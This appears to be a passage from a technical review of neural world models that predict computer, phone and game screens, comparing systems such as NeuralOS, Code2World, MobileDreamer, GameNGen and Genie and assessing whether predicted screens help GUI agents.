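In ordinary video, most of the next frame is already in the last one, slightly shifted. On a computer screen, the picture may stay still for ten seconds, and then one click may replace all of it. Only 2.8% of the frames in the NeuralOS recordings differed strongly from the frame before. A network that copied the previous frame would do well on the rest, so Rivard and colleagues began the first two training stages with that 2.8% alone. The online demo of NeuralOS saves some bandwidth by sending the user only the 32 × 32 blocks that differ from the last frame, but the model still generates every block.

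The screen may also take time to respond to a click. Firefox can take 30 frames to open, which is two seconds at the recording speed. The model has to keep drawing an almost unchanged desktop and then produce a browser window. Frames from early and late in the wait look nearly the same, so the model has to track the click some other way.

Rivard and colleagues tested how DIAMOND, a model designed for games, copes with this. They extended its context window from 4 frames to 64 and gave it the full keyboard and exact cursor positions. They then trained DIAMOND and a fresh copy of NeuralOS for about 48 hours each on a single GPU. DIAMOND drew decent frames until the first folder opened, after which the images degraded badly. More training on its own generated frames helped it recover, but it still couldn't launch an application. The copy of NeuralOS could open and close DOOM, though it had not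 yet learned to open the home folder or draw the cursor. The comparison covers only one short training period, so DIAMOND might have improved with more training.

Before a model can draw the new screen, it has to work out what the user clicked. In *GUI-GenBench*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 image generators on 700 tasks that required drawing interface screens. Vision-language models scored the results, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. When the generators received a screen and a detailed description of the action, the best, Nano Banana Pro, scored 84 overall. When the instructions gave the target only as coordinates, the highest average score one judge gave for achieving the right result was 24, also for Nano Banana Pro. Scores for picture quality stayed much higher, so the generators were drawing convincing screens that showed the result of the wrong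 tap.

The judges disagreed, which limits how much the exact scores mean. On tasks that asked Nano Banana Pro for five screens in a row, one judge's scores averaged 69, while two others' averaged 88 and 92 for the same pictures.

ViMo takes the user's action as a description in words instead of screen coordinates. Luo and colleagues found that a version trained on raw commands with coordinates drew layouts that didn't match what the user was trying to do. But ViMo's approach requires a description of each action. In its training data, people wrote the descriptions for one collection and a language model wrote them for the other.

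Newer image generators have improved how screens look more than how accurately they respond to actions. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) reports that a recent generator, Image2, can produce a plausible next screen that doesn't show the correct result of the action. Its mistakes are concentrated in typing, dragging, scrolling and keyboard commands. It may carry out a different command from the one given, invent text in a document, or change content that should have stayed the same.

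### What the screen doesn't show

Whether a website asks for a password depends on an earlier login that may have left no trace on the page, and whether a folder contains a file depends on what the user did with that file, perhaps an hour ago. A model that receives only the current screenshot and the action can't distinguish these cases, however realistic its images are.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, built a test from cases in real Android apps where two screens look the same but the same action gives different results. In one example, two phones show the same search box in the same folder. On the first phone, the user has just moved a file into that folder, and on the second the user started the move and cancelled it. When both users search for the file by name, only the first phone finds it.

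The test contains 800 such pairs, 200 for each of four kinds of hidden fact:

- whether a file exists in a given place
- what text the user last copied
- the order of songs in a queue or playlist
- whether a timer is running and how long it has left

For each pair, the researchers checked that the model's complete input was identical in every character and pixel, and carried out the action in the real app to confirm that the outcomes differed. A model gets credit for a pair only if both its predictions are right, because a model that always draws the file would be right half the time.

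The test covered three phone models: Code2World and gWorld, which write HTML, and MobileWorld-TEXT, which describes the next screen in words. All three scored zero when given only the current screen and the action, along with any extra context each model normally takes. Those scores were inevitable because a model that adds no randomness always produces the same output from the same input, and one output can't match two different outcomes. The zeros therefore show that the input lacks necessary information, and they can't be used to rank the models.

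Randomness doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that the two histories are equally common. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the true probabilities of each next screen after the two histories, and $q$ is the single prediction that the model has to use for both, the smallest possible average penalty is

$$\min_q \left[\tfrac12\, D(P_A \,\Vert\, q) + \tfrac12\, D(P_B \,\Vert\, q)\right] = \mathrm{JS}(P_A, P_B)$$

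Here $D$ measures how much worse the prediction $q$ does than the true probabilities, and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart $P_A$ and $P_B$ are. The best $q$ is the average of $P_A$ and $P_B$. If the file always appears after one history and never after the other, the model's best prediction gives each outcome a 50% chance, and the penalty is one bit. A larger network or more training data can't reduce this penalty.

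Liu and colleagues then gave the models more information. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each one got right.

| Information in addition to the current screen and action | Code2World | gWorld | MobileWorld-TEXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything the user did and saw before | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Hidden fact, worked out from the best agent's notes | 35 | 37 | 31 |
| Hidden fact, worked out by a specially trained network | 77 | 76 | 60 |
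| Hidden fact, read from the real phone | 87 | 89 | 70 |

The full history contains the answer, but the models seldom used it correctly. Notes from Mobile-Agent-v2, a phone agent that keeps a written record of its progress, worked better, but they recorded what had happened rather than the current state. In 51 cases, the notes gave the outcome for both the target file and a similar distractor file, yet a language model reading them still got the target file's location wrong in 42.

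The specially trained network has only 2 billion parameters and takes less than a second per prediction. But it learned from recordings of the same four kinds of hidden fact, and each question specifies what to look for. It did fairly well outside those conditions, getting files right 75.5% of the time in a test that included a text editor it hadn't trained on. Liu and colleagues also tried ten new kinds of hidden fact, such as whether an app has permission to use the microphone, with questions written by another AI model. The network got both histories right in nine of the ten.

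Even when given the true hidden fact, the models made mistakes, especially with lists. Code2World got every clipboard pair right when it had the copied text, but only 62% of the pairs involving song order.

None of the three models generates pixels, but their limitation comes from their inputs. ViMo and UISim share it because they take only the current screen and the action. NeuralOS also keeps a running memory, which Rivard and colleagues tested by creating a folder, closing the file manager and reopening it later. In training, the gap before reopening had always been 8 frames. The table shows how often NeuralOS drew the new folder after longer gaps, and how often it drew one when none existed.

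| Gap before reopening | Folder drawn when it exists | Folder drawn when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| 64 frames (4 s) | 52% | 3% |
| 128 frames (9 s) | 60% | 0% |
| 256 frames (17 s) | 62% | 2% |

NeuralOS almost never draws a folder that the user didn't create, so its drawings do depend on what the user did earlier. But it loses about four in ten of the folders that the user did create. The losses don't increase with the time since the folder was created, which suggests that the network often fails to register the new folder at all. If its memory faded, it would lose more folders after 17 seconds than after 4.

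### Letting a language model write the screens

*Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, 2025) describes a Google prototype of a generated operating system. A fast language model writes each screen as HTML, so it doesn't have to generate the pixels. The model receives fixed rules for style and layout, plus a record of the user's latest click. If the user clicks "Save Note", the record names the button and the app and includes the text of the note. The browser displays the page as the model writes it, so the screen starts to appear almost at once.

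Letters are always sharp because the browser draws them, and a click that replaces the whole screen is no harder to handle than any other click. The record of each click identifies the button by name, so the model doesn't have to work out what is at a pair of coordinates. The system doesn't need recordings of a real desktop, because the language model makes up the contents of each screen.

Hidden state is a bigger problem when the model writes every screen from scratch, as it does by default. A user who opens the same folder twice may find entirely different files in it. Google's developers can include a list of the user's recent actions in the model's input. A longer list makes the screens fit the context better, but it can also change them in unexpected ways. For example, the calculator may look different to a user who has just visited a shopping cart than to one who has been booking travel.

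The prototype can optionally store every screen it generates and show the stored copy when the user returns. The folder then keeps its contents, and the model doesn't have to compute the screen again. But the stored copy can be out of date. If the user opens a folder, saves a note into it and opens it again, the copy would lack the note unless the system counted this as a new screen. Conventional software avoids both problems because it keeps the list of files separately and redraws the folder from that list every time.

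## Do predicted screens make GUI agents better?

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by clicking, typing and scrolling. Most of these agents look at the current screen and choose an action without predicting its result. A world model could predict the result for them, which would be most useful before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment. Researchers have tested predictions in the form of images, code, words and internal representations, and have also used generated screens to train agents.

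### Propose, predict, choose

Most systems that use previews follow the same procedure at each step:

1. The agent reads the screenshot, the user's goal and the history of earlier actions, and proposes several actions, usually three.
2. A world model $W$ predicts the screen that would follow each proposal.
3. A judge $J$, usually a vision-language model, scores each proposal in light of its predicted result. The agent carries out the one with the highest score.

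In symbols, with $s$ for the current screen, $g$ for the goal and $a_k$ for the proposals,

$$\hat s_k = W(s, a_k), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_k \; J(g, s, a_k, \hat s_k)$$

Suppose the goal is to reply "On my way" and the words are already in the text box. The agent proposes tapping "Send", tapping the paperclip icon or scrolling up. The world model predicts a new message bubble, an attachment menu and older messages, respectively. The judge should prefer the screen with the new bubble.

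The judge can choose only from the agent's proposals, which limits how much the world model can help. If the agent alone is right 67% of the time and at least one of its three proposals is right 70% of the time, perfect predictions raise accuracy by three percentage points. Bad predictions can lower accuracy by more than that, because they can lead the judge to reject a correct action.

### Four kinds of prediction from the same data

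Xu and colleagues trained text, code and diffusion world models on about 80,000 screen changes from recorded phone sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro labelled each change with a description of the difference, a description of the whole next screen, and HTML for that screen. The text and code models have 8 billion parameters, and the diffusion model generates the next screenshot.

The table compares the two kinds of model whose final output is an image, with scores out of 100. Automatic judges gave the first four scores, and image-recognition networks computed the two resemblance scores.

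| Measure | Code, drawn by a browser | Diffusion picture |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the action's result | 96.5 | 79.2 |
| Reveals which type of action came before | 94.6 | 81.0 |
| Individual elements match the real screen | 79.1 | 32.2 |
| Layout matches the real screen | 81.4 | 34.1 |
| Overall resemblance, SigLIP network | 87.1 | 82.2 |
| Overall resemblance, DINOv2 network | 73.9 | 66.9 |

The judges were told to accept grey boxes in place of photographs, which gave code an advantage. But this can't explain most of the gap in matching elements, since the diffusion model's main weakness was text.

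In a separate test of the text models, a judge gave up to five points each for accuracy, completeness and relevance. The trained model scored 12.5 out of 15 for describing the change and 8.1 for describing the whole next screen. The same network without this training scored 9.3 and 6.0. These scores can't be compared with the picture scores.

The formats also differ in length, averaging 122 tokens for a description of a change, 368 for a description of the whole screen and 5,361 for a page of HTML. A long page can exceed the model's output limit, and HTML that is cut off partway may not display at all.

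### Choosing the next tap in recorded sessions

Xu and colleagues then used these models to guide six agents through recorded sessions. A step counts as correct if the agent's action and target match the recording. The table gives the percentage of correct steps for four of the agents.

| Agent | Alone | Judge without predictions | Change in words | Whole screen in words | Code | Diffusion picture | Any of three proposals right |
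|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.6 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.8 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 50.4 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 71.6 | 55.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 75.2 |

For the two Qwen agents, text and code predictions added at most one point, and even a perfect judge could have added only two or three. Diffusion-generated pictures lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 66.61% to 62.05%. Xu and colleagues found that small models often described these pictures as abnormal or unreadable.

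The result for Gemini 3 Flash with code looks too good. It equals the ceiling to two decimal places on familiar tasks, on new tasks and in new apps, which would mean the judge found a correct action every time there was one. The judge came nowhere near that with any other format. An error in the published table seems at least as likely as a real result.

Recorded sessions are also an imperfect test. Several actions may lead to the goal, but only the one in the recording counts.

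### Completing whole tasks

AndroidWorld avoids that problem by running 116 tasks in 20 real apps on an emulator and checking the phone's final state with a program. Xu and colleagues used an agent called M3A, which can run on different language models, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge its three proposals. They didn't test diffusion pictures here. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model behind the agent | Alone | Change in words | Whole screen in words | Code |
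|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.9 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 58.6 |

Describing the change in words helped all four models, though chance alone can shift the score on a single run of 116 tasks by four or five points. Code helped much less than it had on recorded sessions, and on the hardest tasks it cut Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 24.6% to 10.5%. Xu and colleagues attribute the weak results to tasks that involve typing. When an agent was renaming an audio file, for example, the predicted pages joined the old and new names into strings the real phone would never have shown.

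The experiment doesn't include a judge without predictions, so some of the 16-point gain for Gemini 3 Flash with text may come from having a judge at all. Xu and colleagues noticed that Gemini, as the judge, often predicted an action's effect more accurately than the world model did, and sometimes ignored a faulty prediction.

At other times it followed the faulty prediction. In one task, an unwanted "Open with" dialog covered the screen, and two of the agent's three proposals were the same tap to close it. The world model predicted that the dialog would stay open after one of these taps and close after the other. The judge scored the first −0.8 and the second 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1.

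Errors like this do more harm when the agent is already good. Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen3-VL-8B in Mobile-Agent-v3.5, a more elaborate agent that plans and checks its own work. It completed 57.2% of tasks without predictions, 55.2% with descriptions of the change, 51.9% with descriptions of the whole screen and 51.1% with code. In one task, the agent correctly tapped the same button several times in a row. The world model predicted that nothing would change, so the judge treated the repeated taps as a loop and marked down the correct tap.

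### Proposals that are all the same

Small agents often propose the same action several times, which leaves the judge nothing to choose between. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B gave three explanations, each about a different colour, but all three of its proposed actions were taps on the same element. Xu and colleagues measured the spread of the model's choices and found much less variety in phone tasks than in multiple-choice questions about images or in calls to software tools.

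Xu and colleagues tried running the world model before the agent proposed any actions. Each screen in AITZ, a collection of recorded phone sessions, comes with a list of its buttons and other elements, about 35 on average. The world model predicted the result of using each one, and Qwen3-VL-8B chose from those results. With code predictions, it got 70.4% of steps right, compared with 56.0% alone and 58.2% when it judged three of its own proposals. This took 55 times as many tokens as the agent alone. Some of the improvement may also come from the list, which shows the agent exactly what it can tap. Xu and colleagues didn't test the list without predictions.

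Having the agent reconsider only when it was unsure, which happened in about one step in eight, used far fewer tokens. With descriptions of the whole next screen, this method raised accuracy to 61.3% and used hardly more tokens than the agent alone.

### What the running times mean

For the recorded sessions, Xu and colleagues list a time of 41 for Qwen3-VL-8B alone and 71,135 with diffusion pictures, without stating the unit. They say elsewhere that one picture takes about a minute and a half. If the unit is seconds, 71,135 is enough time to draw about 790 pictures, but a decision needs only three. If it is milliseconds, the agent alone would read a prompt of thousands of tokens and answer in 0.04 seconds. No single unit makes both times plausible, so the implied slowdown of about 1,700 times is unreliable. The 550-fold slowdown of diffusion relative to judging proposals without predictions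 comes from the same timings, so it is doubtful too.

The times for AndroidWorld also lack a unit, but they are probably seconds per task. Xu and colleagues give 145 for the M3A agent with Qwen3-VL-8B, and Yu and colleagues give 126 seconds for the same combination. If so, Gemini 3 Flash took about 5 minutes per task on its own, 16 minutes with descriptions of the change and 45 minutes with code.

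### The identity shortcut

A world model can lower its average error by leaving most of the screen unchanged, which Yu and colleagues call an identity shortcut. If tapping a link in a chat opens a browser, a model that takes this shortcut redraws the chat with a few altered details, so the tap appears to the judge to have done nothing.

To measure the shortcut, they shrink screens to grey thumbnails of 64 × 64 pixels and take the average difference $d$ between them, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction $\hat s_{t+1}$ counts as a shortcut if

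$$d(s_t, \hat s_{t+1}) < 0.08 \quad \text{and} \quad d(s_t, \hat s_{t+1}) < d(s_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the current screen and $s_{t+1}$ the real next one. In other words, the prediction is nearly the same as the current screen, and the real screen changed more.

Yu and colleagues tested a diffusion model and Code2World on 2,500 recorded screen changes. Code2World takes the goal, a description of the action, and a screenshot with the action marked by a red circle or arrow. It writes a 1080 × 2400 pixel HTML page, with labels in place of photographs. For both models, shortcuts became more common as the real change grew, and agents that relied on the predictions chose correctly less often.

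The two models fail differently, though. In the published examples, the diffusion model redraws the old screen with slightly altered textures even when the action opened another app. Code2World rarely copies the old screen, and instead writes a tidy, plausible page that isn't the one the action would open. Tiny grey thumbnails may not distinguish these failures well, because two mostly white pages look alike at that size.

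### Predicting a representation instead of a screen

Yu and colleagues try to avoid the shortcut by predicting a list of numbers that represents the next screen. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B and trained it further on 14,276 recorded decisions, which took eight hours on one GPU. The network reads the screenshot, the goal, the last six actions and all three proposals in a single prompt. By the end of the prompt, its internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers, which serves two purposes in training:

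- One part of the network turns the list into a score for each proposal, and learns to give the highest score to the action that the person in the recording took.
- Another part turns the list into a prediction $\hat z$ of the next screen's representation. The target comes from an unmodified copy of Qwen3-VL-8B that reads the real next screenshot.

If the network were trained only to bring $\hat z$ close to its target, it could still take the shortcut, since the old and new screens often have similar representations. Yu and colleagues therefore use a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for telling the right answer apart from wrong ones:

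$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat z \cdot z_{\text{next}}/\tau}}{e^{\hat z \cdot z_{\text{next}}/\tau} + e^{\hat z \cdot z_{\text{now}}/\tau} + \sum_n e^{\hat z \cdot z_n/\tau}}$$

Here $z_{\text{next}}$ represents the real next screen, $z_{\text{now}}$ the current one and each $z_n$ a screen from another recent training example. The dot products measure similarity and reach 1 for identical representations. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, which amplifies small differences in similarity.

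If the prediction has a similarity of 0.9 to the next screen and 0.8 to the current one, the loss is about 0.2, leaving out the screens from other examples. If the prediction copies the current screen and the two similarities swap, the loss rises to about 1.6. The screens from other examples keep the network from getting a low loss just by predicting something different from the current screen.

When the agent is running, the network only scores the proposals, and only when the agent is unsure which one is best.

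### How much comes from predicting the future?

Yu and colleagues tested four agents on two collections of recorded sessions, AndroidControl and AITZ. Predicted screens made with code or diffusion lowered the share of correct steps for every agent on both collections. The team's own method raised it in seven of the eight pairings of agent and collection. The exception was GPT-5.6 on AndroidControl, which fell from 59.8% to 58.5%. GPT-5.6 took 1.14 seconds per step alone, 1.46 seconds with the team's method and 135.20 seconds with diffusion.

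They also ran five agents on AndroidWorld. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | Alone | Code2World | Diffusion picture | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 53.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58.9 | 58.0 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 15.2 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.7 | 28.6 | 33.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.0 | 43.8 | 38.4 | 46.4 |

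Diffusion-generated screens raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 27.68% to 33.93%, the largest gain from either kind of generated screen. That is seven more tasks out of 112, all of them easy. Diffusion lowered the success rate of three of the other four agents, and its average effect across all five was close to zero.

The internal representation helped every agent, by seven points on average. Yu and colleagues explain this by the network's ability to predict what actions will do, but their own breakdown for Qwen3-VL-8B gives most of the credit to something else:

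| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 27.68% |
| Network learns to score the proposals | 36.36% |
| Network also learns to predict the next screen's representation | 38.18% |
| Prediction uses the contrastive loss | 40.18% |

Learning to score proposals accounts for 8.7 of the 12.5 points. It needs no world model, because the network only learns which of several actions a person chose. Predicting the future adds the other 3.8 points, or about four tasks. Yu and colleagues ran the test with one random seed, so a difference that small could be luck.

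The network also makes only one prediction, for the action in the recording, where the usual procedure makes one for each proposal, so it never compares the outcomes of different actions. Yu and colleagues report that predictions taken from the point in the network that scores proposals do not cluster by type of action. They publish a plot that does show such clusters, which would suggest that the network has learned what actions do, but its predictions come from a different point in the network.

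The comparison with generated screens isn't quite fair either, because Yu and colleagues trained their own scorer on thousands of recorded decisions but describe no such training for the judges that read the generated screens. A judge with the same training might make better use of them.

### Sketching the screen in text

Text can also carry the positions of things on the screen. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MobileDreamer*, describe a world model that predicts each screen as a list of elements. Text-recognition software produces such lists from real screenshots, and a model with 8 billion parameters learns to predict the list for the next screen. After the tap on "Send", one line might read:

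`label=text; text="On my way"; bbox=[610,1480,1010,1560]`

The four numbers give the corners of the box around the words.

Ordinary language-model training compares the output with the correct answer token by token, which suits these lists poorly. A list with every element right but in a different order would count as almost entirely wrong, and so would a box that is one pixel off. Cao and colleagues therefore pair each predicted element with a real one, choosing the pairs that give the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair is

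$$C = \lambda_1 (1 - \text{IoU}) - \lambda_2 \log p(\text{label}) + \lambda_3 (1 - \cos)$$

IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The middle term penalizes the wrong kind of element, $\cos$ measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, and the weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. A 200 × 200 pixel box that is one pixel off in each direction has an IoU of 0.98 and incurs almost no penalty.

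This training raised the score for finding the right elements from 0.743 to 0.761, where 1 is perfect. Most of the improvement had already come from ordinary training, since the same model scored 0.435 without any training on sketches. The test is lenient because it counts an element as right if either its position or its text is close enough. A sketch with "Not delivered" where the real screen has "Delivered" would pass.

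The agent can also look more than one step ahead. The world model predicts a sketch for each of three proposed actions, the agent proposes further actions from each sketch, and the world model predicts again. The agent receives the tree of predictions and the real screenshot, then picks its next action. On AndroidWorld, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 60.5% to 65.8%, and four other models gained between 4.3 and 6.7 points. Looking three steps ahead worked no better than looking two, probably because errors build up in the sketches.

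With the sketches, each decision took 19.4 seconds instead of 10.2. The agent needed fewer steps (8.7 instead of 10.8 on tasks it completed both with and without them), but a whole task still took roughly 1.5 times as long.

One result suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from comparing futures. With a single proposal and one step of lookahead, Claude had no alternatives to compare, yet it completed 63.2% of tasks, a gain of 2.6 points and half of the total gain. A gain this small could be chance, or the agent may have used the preview in some other way.

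Cao and colleagues also list lower scores for ViMo, which draws phone screens with a diffusion model. They copied those scores from the ViMo paper, which used a different agent, so the comparison can't show that sketches work better than pictures.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

On AndroidWorld, predictions written as code added an average of 1.3 points across the agents tested by Xu and colleagues and 1.0 across those tested by Yu and colleagues. Descriptions of the change added 7.7 points in the study by Xu and colleagues, and sketches added 5.3 in the study by Cao and colleagues. The descriptions and sketches came from different world models and were tested with different agents, but in both studies every agent improved with them.

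On recorded sessions, code helped all the agents that Xu and colleagues tested but hurt all those that Yu and colleagues tested. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues used their own code model, which scored 85 on the prediction measures, while Yu and colleagues used Code2World, which scored 76. Xu and colleagues had also trained their model on recordings from the same collections as the test. The scorer that Yu and colleagues trained had a similar advantage on collections it had seen. On GUI-Odyssey, which it hadn't seen, it improved two agents by only 1.0 and 0.1 points.

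The agents' scores without a world model differ by more than most of the gains from adding one. M3A with Qwen3-VL-8B completed 40.1% of AndroidWorld tasks in Xu and colleagues' tests and 27.7% in Yu and colleagues' tests. Differences in the sampled tasks, step limits or software settings could explain this gap. GPT-4o completed 19.3% in a simple agent that Cao and colleagues built and 39.4% when they used it in an M3A-style agent. A developer could therefore gain more from a better agent than from any of these world models, and the tests with Mobile-Agent-v3.5 suggest that a better agent may also benefit less from a world model.

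### Training on imagined sessions

A world model can also generate training data for an agent before deployment. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B carry out tasks inside their code model, starting from real AndroidControl screenshots. They then filtered the sessions with GPT-5.4 and trained the agent on those that remained.

On recorded AndroidControl sessions, the share of correct steps fell from 40.2% to 28.7%. But on AndroidWorld, the share of completed tasks rose from 40.1% to 45.0%, then fell to 41.6% with more training.

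Most of the loss came from taps in the wrong place. The code model simplified pages and moved buttons towards the middle, so the agent learned to tap there. For example, a real stopwatch screen has a "Lap" button on the left, but the code model omitted it and centred the remaining buttons.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the practice improved the agent's planning, which matters more for completing a whole task. Another possible explanation is that in AndroidWorld, M3A taps by picking a numbered element from a list instead of giving coordinates, so a habit of tapping in the middle does little harm. The gain of about five points is also close to what chance could produce.

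### Training on drawn sessions

*AutoGUIWorld*, by a team at Tencent's Hunyuan, uses an image generator to make practice sessions for desktop software without running the software. It builds each session in stages:

1. The system picks an operating system, a visual style and a starting situation, and the image generator Image2 draws the first screenshot.
2. A language model writes a task that fits the screenshot. A planner then lists the actions and what each should change on screen.
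3. At each step, another model turns the planned change into detailed instructions, and Image2 edits the latest screenshot to match.
4. A separate model finds the coordinates of each button that the plan uses, and automatic checks remove faulty steps.

The planner specifies what each action will do, so the image generator doesn't have to predict it. This avoids much of the difficulty that ViMo and similar models face. A vision-language model that audited 42,526 desktop steps still flagged 3.0% of the pictures as not matching the action. Removing steps with invalid actions or wrong targets reduced this to 2.1%.

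A wrong predicted screen also does less harm in training than in a preview. The agent learns to choose the next action from the current screenshot, the task and the earlier steps, and it doesn't learn to produce the screen that follows. If that screen is wrong but the next planned action makes sense on it, the example can still be useful.

The team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, on 79,266 steps and tested it on real software.

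| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Ubuntu) | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| macOSWorld | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 14.0% | 32.2% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding the right place to click) | 31.7% | 57.1% |

The last row suggests that much of the improvement came from more accurate clicking, whereas imagined sessions made clicking less accurate in the phone experiment. *AutoGUIWorld* trained on detailed screenshots with separately located targets, while Xu and colleagues trained on the agent's own taps on simplified pages. The two projects also used different agents, platforms and amounts of data, so screen format may explain only part of the difference in results.

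Training on generated sessions also worked better than training on real ones in one comparison. The same model, trained on 350,000 examples from people using real desktops, scored lower on all four tests of whole tasks, with 16.8% on ScienceBoard. But the two versions ran with different settings during testing, which could account for some of the gap.

The cost is modest because the developer pays for each picture only once. At Google's price of 5.2 cents per Nano Banana 2.1 picture, 79,266 pictures would cost about \$4,100, not counting rejected ones. Previewing three proposals at each step of a 12-step task would cost as much after about 2,200 tasks.

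More training in an application didn't always improve performance there. Chrome supplied 44% of the training steps, but after training, the model's score on Chrome tasks fell from 39.0% to 26.0% on OSWorld and from 11.2% to zero on Windows Agent Arena.

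## What do generated frames buy in games and explorable worlds?

A phone agent can often choose its next tap as well from a written description as from a picture, but a person playing a game wants to see it, so the frames themselves are the product. Games conventionally produce them with a game engine, software that stores the game's objects, applies its rules and draws the result. An engine does this exactly and with little computation, so a pixel-level world model has to offer players or developers something else.

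### Copies of one game

The best-known systems of 2024, GameNGen and Oasis, each imitated a game that already existed.

GameNGen generates DOOM at 20 frames per second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each frame. Four denoising steps take 40 milliseconds and the decoder takes 10. More steps didn't help. In one test, four steps gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 32.6 decibels and 64 steps gave 32.2. Valevski and colleagues suggest that DOOM needs few steps because its pictures vary little and the earlier frames determine most of the next one. A distilled version with a single step ran at 50 frames per second and had a PSNR of 31.1 decibels.

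Human raters shown short clips picked out the real DOOM from the generated version only slightly more often than chance. Valevski and colleagues then tested three-second clips from sessions that had already run for 5 to 10 minutes, by which time drift should have been visible. Over 150 comparisons, the raters chose the real game exactly half the time. But raters who see only three seconds can't tell whether a door the player opened four minutes earlier is still open. The researchers, who knew the system's weaknesses, could often identify the real game within a few seconds.

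GameNGen receives only the last three seconds of play, but it can track ammunition for much longer because the count appears in the status bar of every frame. The network also appears to infer the player's location from the view, and to use the ammunition and health counts to predict whether the enemies in an area are dead. Lengthening the context window from 4 frames to 64 raised the PSNR by only 0.1 decibels, but this is weak evidence about memory because a test that scores one frame at a time rarely requires any.

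GameNGen accurately reproduces only the parts of the game that its training recordings cover. Valevski and colleagues trained one version on sessions by an automatic player that had learned the game, and another on random key presses. Three seconds into a rollout near the start of a level, the two were almost equally close to the real game, with a PSNR of 20.9 for the first and 20.2 for the second. Further into the level, where random key presses seldom lead, the first scored 20.2 and the second 16.5. The trained player also missed some parts of the game, and GameNGen makes mistakes there.

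Oasis imitates Minecraft, a game in which players dig up the landscape and build with the blocks. Decart reported 47 ms of computing per frame on Nvidia H100 chips, enough for 20 frames per second at a height of 360 pixels. Decart and Etched's *Oasis* (2024) shows that the model learned some of the game's rules from video, such as that eating restores health and that a shovel digs faster than bare hands. The two companies put a playable version online but published no quality score and no test with human raters.

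Players soon found that the game's world did not persist. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, noted that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground produced a new world. In Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered Minecraft runs without a game engine*, the reviewer complained that even digging a hole put the player back above ground. The likely cause is the short context window. Once the player has stared at the sky long enough, the window contains only sky, and any landscape is a plausible continuation. Decart and Etched listed limited memory and imprecise inventories among the game's faults, and expected larger models and more data to fix most of them.

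### Worlds from a prompt

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in August 2025, generates a world to move through from a typed description, rather than imitating a particular game. It runs at 1280 × 720 and 24 frames per second, and further typed instructions can change the weather or add a character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and that its visual memory reaches back about one minute. In their example, trees beside a temple move in and out of view and look the same at the start, after 20 seconds and after 40.

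GWM Worlds 2, from the video-generation company Runway, and Genie 4 appeared in the autumn of 2026. They have the same picture size and frame rate, and both generate sound, including speech.

| | Genie 3 | GWM Worlds 2 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user controls | Movement, and typed events such as a storm | The camera, and typed actions for any character or the scene | Movement and camera, and typed changes to the scene and its sound |
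| Session length | 60 seconds for subscribers at first, now three minutes | No preset limit | One to two minutes |
| Limits that the maker admits | Few kinds of action for agents, independent characters, legible text, exact real places | Fast camera turns, long-term memory, picture quality lost to speed | Objects that change or vanish, independent characters, legible text, exact real places, accurate sound |

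Genie 3 now allows longer sessions than Genie 4. Google raised Genie 3's sessions to three minutes when it opened Genie 4 to subscribers, according to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026). For Genie 4, Google DeepMind's product page lists about a minute of continuous interaction. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, which is also the limit on developers' sessions. The Genie 4 figures are compatible if a session can last two minutes but the picture is reliable for only part of it.

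Google and Runway describe their models as responding in real time, but neither company gives the delay in milliseconds.

Google also warns that objects and details drift more in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around the scene. Users mostly move and edit in Genie 4, so ordinary use makes the drift worse. Legible text often appears only when the opening description contains it, so a score or ammunition counter, which GameNGen uses as a kind of memory, might be unreliable in a Genie 4 world.

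### How Runway's model keeps track

According to Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), a session begins with a first picture and a written description of the scene, the characters and the "laws", such as how gravity works or whether the camera follows a character. The model then receives a stream of actions in ordinary words. Each has a start and end time and applies to one character or to the whole scene, so a guard can speak while the room floods.

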